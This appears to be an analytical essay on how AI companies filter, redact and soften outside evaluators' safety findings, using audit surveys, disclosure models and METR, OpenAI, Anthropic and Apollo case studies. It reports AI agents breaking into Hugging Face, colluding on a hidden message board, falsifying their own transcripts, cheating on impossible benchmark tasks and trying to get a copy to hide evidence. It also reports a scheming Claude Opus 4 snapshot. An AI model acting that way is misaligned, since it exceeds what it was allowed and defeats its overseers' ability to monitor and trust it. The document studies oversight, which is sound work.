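A larger survey the same year gave lower figures, though even these make such instructions fairly common. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, reported that 23% of about 10,000 internal auditors worldwide had at some point been told to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 11% preferred not to answer, and he suspects that some of them had been under pressure too. Among heads of audit the figure was 29%, still well below the 55% in the North American study. The worldwide survey covered many more countries and asked a stricter question, limited to "valid" findings and "significant"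 changes. Miller's slides describe the North American study as a flash survey, so people who had received such instructions may also have been more likely to respond.

Of the heads of audit who reported pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source. Junior auditors most often named their own department, at 44%. Rittenberg suggests innocent explanations for pressure from within the department, such as inexperienced staff raising trivial issues or writing unclear drafts. Even so, an AI company's safety team could weaken a finding before anyone from the commercial side sees it, because the team's head anticipates what executives will accept.

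Some of what auditors experience as pressure is honest disagreement about facts. *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) notes that an auditor and an executive could sometimes settle a request to change a finding by talking it through. In one case, the IT director of a large retailer wanted key findings deleted from a report on technical controls, but confidence in the audit's quality helped get them reported. The article also describes pressure to keep findings from particular people so that they could plausibly deny knowing about them.

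Like an AI company's safety staff, internal auditors work for the company whose problems they report. They have some protections that safety staff may lack, including a professional code of ethics and often a direct line to a board committee. Safety staff therefore plausibly face at least as much pressure, but these surveys can't show it. An outside evaluator keeps its own copy of its findings, so deleting a conclusion is riskier than it would be with an internal audit.

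### How much a biased messenger can convey

An executive who knows that the safety team leans slightly towards launching may not be able to recover the team's exact finding by allowing for that lean. Economists have studied this problem with models of "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. It shows that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

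Suppose the severity of a finding is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The executive sets her level of caution equal to the severity she expects. The messenger knows the exact severity but wants 0.05 less caution than it warrants. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the caution they want and the caution they get.

Exact numbers become unreliable when the messenger wants the executive to be slightly less cautious. If the executive believed every number, the messenger would report a finding of 0.60 as 0.55. The executive would learn to add 0.05, so the messenger would report 0.50, and so on until the numbers meant nothing. Broad grades can remain informative because lowering a finding by a whole grade would reduce caution by more than the messenger wants.

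With a bias of 0.05, the messenger can convey at most three grades of severity. The lowest covers severities from 0 to about 0.53, the middle one runs up to about 0.87, and the highest covers the rest. The executive responds to each grade with a level of caution equal to the average of its range, which is about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. If a finding is on the boundary between the lowest and middle grades, the messenger wants caution of about 0.48. That is halfway between 0.27 and 0.70, so he doesn't mind which of the two grades he reports. He prefers the middle grade if the finding is slightly more severe, and the lowest if it is less severe.

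| Messenger wants less caution by | Most grades possible | Cuts between grades | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The last column compares the executive's average squared error with what it would be if she had heard nothing. Even a small bias noticeably increases her error, and at 0.25 the messenger can't convey anything. Most of the loss is at the mild end of the scale. With a bias of 0.05, a finding of moderate severity, say 0.50, gets the same grade as a trivial one. The highest grade is narrow, so the executive learns a lot when someone who wants to launch says that a problem is very serious.

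Reporting only a coarse grade also leaves the messenger worse off. If he could commit in advance to reporting the exact severity, his average loss would be 0.0025, because the executive would always be 0.05 more cautious than the messenger liked. When he reports one of three grades, his average loss is about 0.018, roughly seven times as much. A safety team might therefore welcome a rule requiring it to forward the evaluator's own text, as long as the rule was set before the team knew what the text said.

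The model assumes that the messenger knows the severity perfectly, that the executive knows how biased the messenger is, and that both reason without mistakes. Then the executive's estimate of the severity is often imprecise but correct on average. A real executive who underestimates how much her staff want to launch will be too relaxed about the risk. The model also fits a remark in a corridor, such as "Nothing here should worry us", better than a written claim about the evaluator's conclusion. The remark is very close to cheap talk, whereas the executive could check the written claim against the report.

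### Why companies can keep bad results quiet

The theory predicts something very different when the company can prove what an evaluator found. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of work to Grossman and Milgrom, who assumed in 1981 that people can withhold information but can't lie about it.

If every company had an evaluator's report scoring its safeguards from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and could either publish the report or stay silent, almost all of them would publish without being forced to. This is because outsiders would take silence as a sign of a low score. If all the companies stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so any company with a score above 0.5 would publish. Outsiders would then realise that the silent companies scored between 0 and 0.5 and would assume 0.25, so companies above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue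 until only the very worst had any reason to stay silent.

This argument needs outsiders to know that a report exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens if they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has no report at all. A silent company might then be hiding something or might have nothing to show, and outsiders have to average over both possibilities. A company with a report will publish if its score, *t* or higher, is at least as good as what outsiders assume about silence. The cut-off is where the two are equal:

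*t* = (½ × ½ + ½*t* × ½*t*) ÷ (½ + ½*t*)

In the top line, companies without a report have an average quality of ½, and companies hiding a score below *t* average ½*t*. The equation simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Companies therefore withhold the worst 41% of results. Outsiders rate every silent company at 0.41, although the ones hiding a report average only 0.21. Companies with no report are rated too low, since their average is 0.5.

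Companies can withhold bad results even when outsiders have only a little doubt that a report exists. If the chance that no report exists is *p*, companies withhold the worst √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*) of results, which is 24% when *p* is 10% and 9% when *p* is 1%. METR's silent-exit clause is a real case of Dye's condition, because it can leave outsiders unable to tell whether there was anything to report. A board that doesn't know which evaluations the safety team has commissioned is in the same position.

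Dye's argument also applies to parts of a finding. A director who reads that testers succeeded in 18 of 60 attempts doesn't know whether the evaluator attached a caveat, so she can infer little from not seeing one in the summary. If every summary had to state the evaluator's caveats or say that there were none, a summary that did neither would look suspicious.

In these models, outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and a company suffers no consequences if someone later discovers a hidden report. Less suspicious outsiders would let companies hide more, while the risk of leaks or legal penalties would lead them to hide less.

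### When the safety team sides with the product team

In the models so far, the person passing on the finding acts alone. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies adds the possibility of a deal. It has three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. She can't forge evidence, but she can hide it by claiming she found nothing, and the agent can pay her to do so.

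In an AI company, the board could be the principal, the deployment team the agent, and the safety team the supervisor. Suppose the Lapwing finding would delay the launch, and the deployment team would lose 10 units in bonuses and standing. The deployment team would then offer the safety team up to 10 units to keep the finding quiet, so the board has to make reporting it worth at least 10 to the safety team. Alternatively, the board can reduce what the deployment team has to lose, for instance by not tying bonuses to the launch date. This is probably more practical, since few companies would pay safety staff a bounty for every problem that delays a product.

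Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent can make secret deals and rely on each other to keep them. Colleagues at an AI company are more likely to exchange goodwill than money, and a favour may benefit the recipient less than it burdens the giver. If a favour sets the deployment team back by 10 but benefits the safety team by only 4, a reward slightly above 4 is enough to outweigh the favour. But managers can also punish people, and may lose very little by doing so. Miller describes a head of audit who took a problem to the board over an executive's objections and was then excluded from key executive meetings.

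The same reasoning applies to external evaluators if we treat the public or a regulator as the principal. An evaluator that depends on a company for access and future work has a reason to go easy on it. A field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make reports more truthful.

### Whether an intermediary can help

Every extra person in the chain may have motives of their own, but in cheap-talk models, an intermediary with the right bias can serve the decision-maker better than direct communication would. Maxim Ivanov showed in 2010 that, for the kind of problem in the table above, there is always some self-interested mediator who serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one could.

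Suppose the messenger wants 0.25 less caution than a finding warrants, and so couldn't convey anything to the executive directly. Instead, he tells a mediator whether the severity is above 0.83. She tells the executive "severe" whenever he says it is, and also one time in ten when he says it isn't. Otherwise she says "not severe". Because some reports of "severe" are false, the executive responds to them with caution of 0.75, rather than the 0.92 that an accurate report would have called for. This milder response makes the messenger willing to admit to severe findings, and the executive's uncertainty falls by a quarter.

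The mediator in this example wants about 0.17 more caution than the executive does, so she is willing to raise the occasional false alarm. A safety team that is more cautious than management might therefore get more honesty out of a product team than management could. But it would be a mistake to build a reporting process on this, because the mediator has to mix in false alarms at exactly the right rate, and she helps very little when the messenger's bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, even the best possible mediator only reduces the remaining uncertainty from 19.1% to 19.0%.

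Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied chains of intermediaries and found that, if nobody in the chain randomises, passing a message through it can never convey more than direct communication would. Less information gets through when the intermediaries are more biased, but their order doesn't matter. These results assume that intermediaries know only what they are told, so they don't cover a safety team that knows how account monitoring works and can tell the executive something the evaluator couldn't.

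How much an intermediary can distort a finding also depends on what she knows. Suppose an unbiased evaluator rates severity on a scale from 0 to 1, divided into ten equal bands, and the intermediary sees only the band. She wants 0.05 less caution than the middle of the band suggests, but reporting the band below would reduce caution by 0.10, so she gains nothing. She can therefore report all ten bands accurately, leaving only 1% of the uncertainty. If she knew the exact severity, she could convey at most three grades. Safety staff usually need to read the whole report to do their jobs, so a company can't get this benefit simply by withholding the details from them. It could instead have the evaluator send its overall rating straight to the executive and let the safety team add comments separately.

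## What changes between an evaluator's private report and the published one?

If a safety team softens an evaluator's finding before passing it to an executive, outsiders will probably never see either version. Edits before publication are easier to study because the evaluator has both versions. When a company asks for changes to the private report, the evaluator can tell the public roughly what changed. METR has done this repeatedly since 2025, and four of its engagements show what companies could remove and what effect METR thought the removals had.

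These accounts don't show what executives learned. A chief executive may have read all of a private report that her lawyers later cut for publication, or only two lines of a report that her company later published in full. The accounts also come from METR, which can't describe redacted material in much detail without revealing it.

### GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR's report included a "note on independence", and OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. In a later comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

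The public still couldn't read the exact wording of OpenAI's answers to the checklist questions, though METR's conclusions rested partly on them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. In a report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR included a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, for example that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR thought the summary was accurate, but it hadn't verified the assurances and assumed they were true. Here METR was itself an intermediary, passing OpenAI's claims to the public in shortened form, so a reader of the table might not know if OpenAI had qualified an answer.

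The missing context about the interim report might have helped outsiders judge what OpenAI had heard from METR when it decided to release GPT-5.

METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had received sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the staff would check for confidential material and would not judge the report's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

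METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models. But under terms like these, better access also gives the company more to veto, because more of the evaluator's conclusions depend on what the company disclosed in confidence. An evaluator that used only public access would find less but could publish all of it.

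The same terms still applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. It also described incidents, which OpenAI had shared, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff approved the post that included these findings, which is decent evidence that they were reviewing for confidentiality and not for tone. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with a conclusion that threatened a release, since METR judged overall that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

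### Anthropic's sabotage risk report

In the second engagement, Anthropic wrote the report and METR reviewed it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe. On 20 August 2025, it gave METR a full draft showing the proposed redactions and their replacement text. It also shared a review by one of its internal teams.

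Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as on the argument. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers considered four things:

- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether they agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
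- whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one in place, so readers could see which arguments had gaps. Its reasons were the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR accepted both.

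Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and the evidence included a confidential estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train it. METR asked for one change, recommending that Anthropic summarise what it had redacted on this point. The final report then told readers that METR had received such an estimate, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered these the only redactions that were material to its assessment. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but not the number itself, which METR couldn't directly verify.

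An earlier version of METR's review raised 23 issues with Anthropic's report, six of them significant, and the published version raised 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had revised its report to deal with many of the original issues, and some of the 12 were new, so the lower total doesn't mean that Anthropic talked METR out of half its criticisms. For example, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

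A non-disclosure agreement also let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, with the same informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers had. Anthropic made no changes.

Some caveats disappeared after publication through no action of the company. METR had wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* said METR had verified the claims for which Anthropic cited confidential evidence, which is considerably more than METR said it had done.

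When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again read the unredacted text. This time it published two versions of its own review, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers could trace at least some of the changes.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a single assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between February and March the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

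According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response, to correct errors or add information. METR regarded this arrangement as a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had submitted some reports for approval.

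But the companies could still influence the report by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it had a fairly high bar for objecting. It acknowledged that the companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it hadn't marked every removal. Anonymising a finding can also limit what a reader can do with it. A reader who learns that one of four companies has weak monitoring knows something about the industry, but she can't tell which company's board to ask about it.

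A company could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved the use of any of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. This "silent exit" makes Dye's model of withheld results relevant to AI evaluation. The four participants METR named evidently stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined, received a bad private report and left. The option to leave could also have affected the four that stayed, because each negotiated over redactions while it could still withdraw.

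METR let companies back out because a company is more willing to let outsiders examine its internal models for the first time if it has that option. Without it, there might have been no report. But the option also means that the companies in the final report may be the ones with the least to hide, so it would be risky to generalise from them to the rest of the industry.

METR also made some cuts itself. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

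All of these limits appear in a footnote to the executive summary. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, leaves them out and describes the work as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. It isn't unusual for an organisation to give donors a short version, but the omission shows that an evaluator can drop caveats from its own finding when it writes for a new audience, just as company staff can.

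### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate from its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

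OpenAI set the period for investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The scope did not include agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed elsewhere.

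The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and closely matched questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the investigators' answer was essentially yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, and OpenAI had a good reason to want it. But the list left out three questions from METR's earlier post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.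 A report that covers the benchmark's contribution but not that of OpenAI's training will tend to direct attention to the benchmark, even if every sentence is accurate, so the choice of questions can reframe the findings before anyone writes a draft.

#### What OpenAI removed

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

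The largest visible cut was to the raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private report quoted over 100, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators kept the excerpts they thought most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets.

A paraphrase usually keeps the gist of an excerpt, but it can remove clues to the agent's attitude. When one agent found the message board, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD!", which readers can see because this excerpt was one of the 30. When another agent successfully tested a way of faking records of its own actions, readers get only the label "[Excitement]" and a summary. The loss matters more when a passage is ambiguous. One agent considered keeping a hacking method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". The investigators thought it might have been worried about people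 noticing, or just have meant a software fix. They could quote that passage, so readers can judge for themselves. In another case, they were so unsure what an excerpt meant that they thought a paraphrase would give a false sense of precision. They reported only that the agent seemed uncertain whether its technique could pass off a faked success as a genuine one.

OpenAI also redacted some context about the training and use of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Other redactions remove parts of the investigators' reasoning. For example, the agents' containers sometimes reset, wiping part of the record. One calculation put the loss at 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The investigators thought that was too high and settled on 3 to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to take the correction on trust. A separate check gave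 a similar figure, so this redaction matters little.

#### How the drafts changed

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They sent OpenAI at least six versions of the report.

| Version sent | Evidence so far | State of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | About 285 selected transcripts of agents' work, plus the full message-board records, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit | No confident conclusions, because the investigators didn't know how complete the data were |
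| 2 August | The same | Significant edits after OpenAI's first comments |
| 7 August | The same, after a second visit | Much longer, with a warning that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 13 August | The same, plus OpenAI's estimate that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity | Edits after comments and redactions |
| 19 August | About 1,300 transcripts, after a third visit | Expanded again, with new findings |
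| 21 August | The same | Edits after further comments and redactions |

OpenAI sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August, and the report came out two days later.

The most important change was in the evidence. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but said they would continue without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to continue without it because, it said, the full set would take much longer to assemble. Four days later the investigators sent a draft that described a very large gap. They had checked 15 messages about the attack, and only three had an author who appeared in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a bigger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the investigators back to study a set that turned out to be nearly complete.

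The investigators don't say why OpenAI changed course. It may have supplied the missing data because that was the easiest way to remove a prominent caveat about the gap, which would have looked bad in public. If so, the right to publish limitations may be valuable even to an evaluator that can't publish all its evidence.

The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the actions in their own transcripts. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, although the cases they saw were all small tests. Readers would not have learned about this if METR had published the draft of 7 August. Delay can stop a finding from being useful, but this delay of more than two weeks made the finding considerably better.

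OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and the investigators made "edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. By contrast, METR said company review hadn't changed the tone of its reports on OpenAI's models or its review for Anthropic. Outsiders can't judge how much the edits to this report mattered, because METR hasn't published the drafts and the investigators were also revising them to reflect a thousand new transcripts. If a sentence about the agents' deception became milder between 7 and 19 August, either the transcripts or a comment from OpenAI could have been the cause.

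OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It had 37 pages and the outside investigation's had 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and had seen all their drafts. The investigators saw none of OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. If OpenAI had misdescribed their findings, they could have objected only after journalists had read both documents.

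### The redaction summary statement

The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report both begin with a "redaction summary statement". In each, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. If a company had removed something important and couldn't agree with METR on how to describe the gap, METR would have had to qualify the statement.

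An unqualified statement means the evaluator judged that no unmarked redaction removed anything its conclusions depended on. The company may still have removed a lot. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report, for example, removed supporting details without affecting the statement.

Suppose the company redacts from the invented Lapwing finding the remark that the testers' success rate was still climbing, on the grounds that the trend reveals how its safeguard works. The evaluator could still honestly issue an unqualified statement, because its conclusion is that a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards, and 18 successes in 60 attempts are enough to support that. But readers would no longer know that 18 in 60 is a minimum.

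Evaluators can also change a conclusion to fit the evidence that remains. If the Lapwing evaluator had concluded that attackers with more time would succeed more often, it might drop that claim once the trend was removed. The missing trend would then not matter to any conclusion in the published report, and the statement would still be true. There's no sign that METR has done this, but the statement wouldn't rule it out. An evaluator could prevent this by making the statement refer to the conclusions in its private report instead.

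The statement is still useful despite these weaknesses. A company that wants to remove an important fact has to accept either a note in the text or a warning on the first page. And if METR always includes a statement, readers will be suspicious of a future report without one, as they should be according to the theory of disclosure.

### Did the terms prevent independence?

Some readers thought the Hugging Face investigation wasn't independent enough to be called independent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticized only OpenAI, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. If companies wouldn't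 agree to this, the commenter thought legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents.

Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive claims and thought the investigation set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. They also worried about the next incident, because no law required OpenAI to invite them and a company that expects a harsh report may decide not to invite anyone.

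The report's contents support METR on one point. OpenAI had the power to redact, but the published version still contains plenty that it would presumably have preferred to keep quiet. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and mostly did it anyway, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

The commenter has a stronger case about scope. The investigators could reach their own conclusions, but only about a period that OpenAI had chosen and questions that it had agreed to. They dealt with this about as well as they could, by listing the questions they hadn't covered and mentioning events before and after the period. People who summarise the report can easily leave this information out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, kept some of it even in a thread of short posts, by telling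 readers that OpenAI had defined the period. For the questions the investigators didn't cover, the public still has only OpenAI's own account. The precedent would be better if the next investigators could choose their own dates.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

Comparing private and public reports can't reveal what an evaluator chose to leave out of both. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Since drafting comes before the company sees anything, this concern may already have affected the private version.

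METR described leaving unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report when they were weak and beside the point. Careful authors do cut such claims, but if weak flattering claims could stay in, the report would favour the companies even though each cut was defensible. Dibble's messengers similarly questioned a test's validity only after a low score. METR hasn't said how many claims it dropped or whether it held favourable ones to the same standard, so outsiders can't estimate the size of the effect.

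METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access to models, and they have also given it free usage. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That isn't true of all METR's work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it tested with no company involvement, which it can do with any model once the public has access. But it couldn't have studied the companies' internal agents or OpenAI's transcripts without permission. As evaluators move from released models to internal ones, they will probably have more to lose by offending a company.

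Most of what is known about self-censorship comes from METR's own footnotes. Another evaluator could make the same compromises without mentioning them, so it would be unfair to conclude from these footnotes that METR censors itself more than others do.

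## Do outside findings reach deployment decisions and change them?

Companies rarely publish what their decision-makers read before a release, so outsiders have to infer whether an evaluator's finding influenced the decision. They can compare what the evaluator reported with what the company did, check whether the finding arrived before the decision, and consider what people involved in the decision say later. None of this proves influence, because the company might have acted the same way without the finding. For example, if a company fixes a flaw soon after an evaluator reports it, the company's own staff may have found the flaw before the report.

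The cases that outsiders can study may not be typical either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. One excerpt makes the evaluator's work confidential and requires OpenAI's written approval before publication. An evaluator whose warning OpenAI had ignored might therefore need OpenAI's permission to say so. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but by then people will probably have stopped using the model.

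OpenAI wrote that the post would explain how outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions. In one example, biology experts tried their own scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and scored how much the models would help a novice, and OpenAI included the scores in its overall assessment. In another, reviewers' comments changed how OpenAI tested a model. But the post doesn't describe any release that OpenAI delayed, restricted or cancelled because of an outside finding. A company that wants credit for listening to evaluators would probably mention such a case, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had no clear case by November 2025.

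### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone can download the model and retrain it. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, the level at which the company's framework requires special protections. It trained versions of the model as an attacker might, and asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers read details of the training data and a draft of OpenAI's paper, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers who wrote it.

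According to METR (2025), its recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on releases. Outsiders rarely know even this much about where a finding went.

OpenAI and METR count the adopted recommendations differently. In the model card, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. METR made 17 recommendations and understood OpenAI to count 9 of them as adopted, but METR marks only 8 as implemented in its own table. The difference is probably due to a recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed.

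Another discrepancy, in the number of high-urgency recommendations, is harder to explain. METR gave six of its recommendations that label. If the other reviewers made only the remaining five, at most 11 could have had it, but OpenAI counted 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or split some up, but it doesn't explain its count in the card.

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the three high-urgency recommendations that it didn't adopt:

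- Reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from a full rerun.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, when setting its danger thresholds. OpenAI replied that no other test measured the same thing.
- They wanted a comparison that allowed for closed models refusing some requests. OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks, so it would learn little.

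These replies are specific enough for another expert to dispute. OpenAI has given no public reasons for rejecting the other eight recommendations, although METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for the METR recommendations that were rejected. In a later post, OpenAI says that it "provided rationales for those we did not adopt", which describes what METR received more accurately than what the public can read.

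The review did change the evidence. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also added training data in which another model had deliberately put errors into biology procedures, and built a new troubleshooting test from procedures that aren't available online. The retrained model still scored below the expert thresholds on both tests. OpenAI therefore had better evidence for a release it was already planning, but this case doesn't show what it would have done if the extra tests had indicated danger.

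The reviewers also had no chance to give an opinion on the release itself. METR reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and only if staff could carry them out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. A reviewer could not, for example, have recommended three more months of testing. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about protective measures.

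METR could not find out how close the results had come to changing the decision. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement holistically. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. OpenAI also asked METR to cut a passage from its account of this exchange because it mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but comparing the two versions would have been the most direct way for readers to see what the review had changed.

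### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo concluded that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic should not deploy it, whether inside the company or to the public. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the May 2025 system card.

Anthropic also printed Apollo's caveats. Apollo thought the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed, and that its attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. The card gave readers Apollo's conclusion, the strength of that conclusion, the caveats and the recommendation in Apollo's own words.

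Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) correctly reported that Apollo's advice concerned an early version of the model. But when it quoted Apollo's sentence about the model's attempts to write self-spreading malware and forge legal documents, it left out the last clause, which said the attempts would likely have failed. Shortening a finding in this way can make it sound more severe, though company staff can also shorten one so that it sounds less severe.

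Anthropic largely agreed with Apollo. It had found much the same behaviour in its own tests of the snapshot, and it called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and that details such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial.

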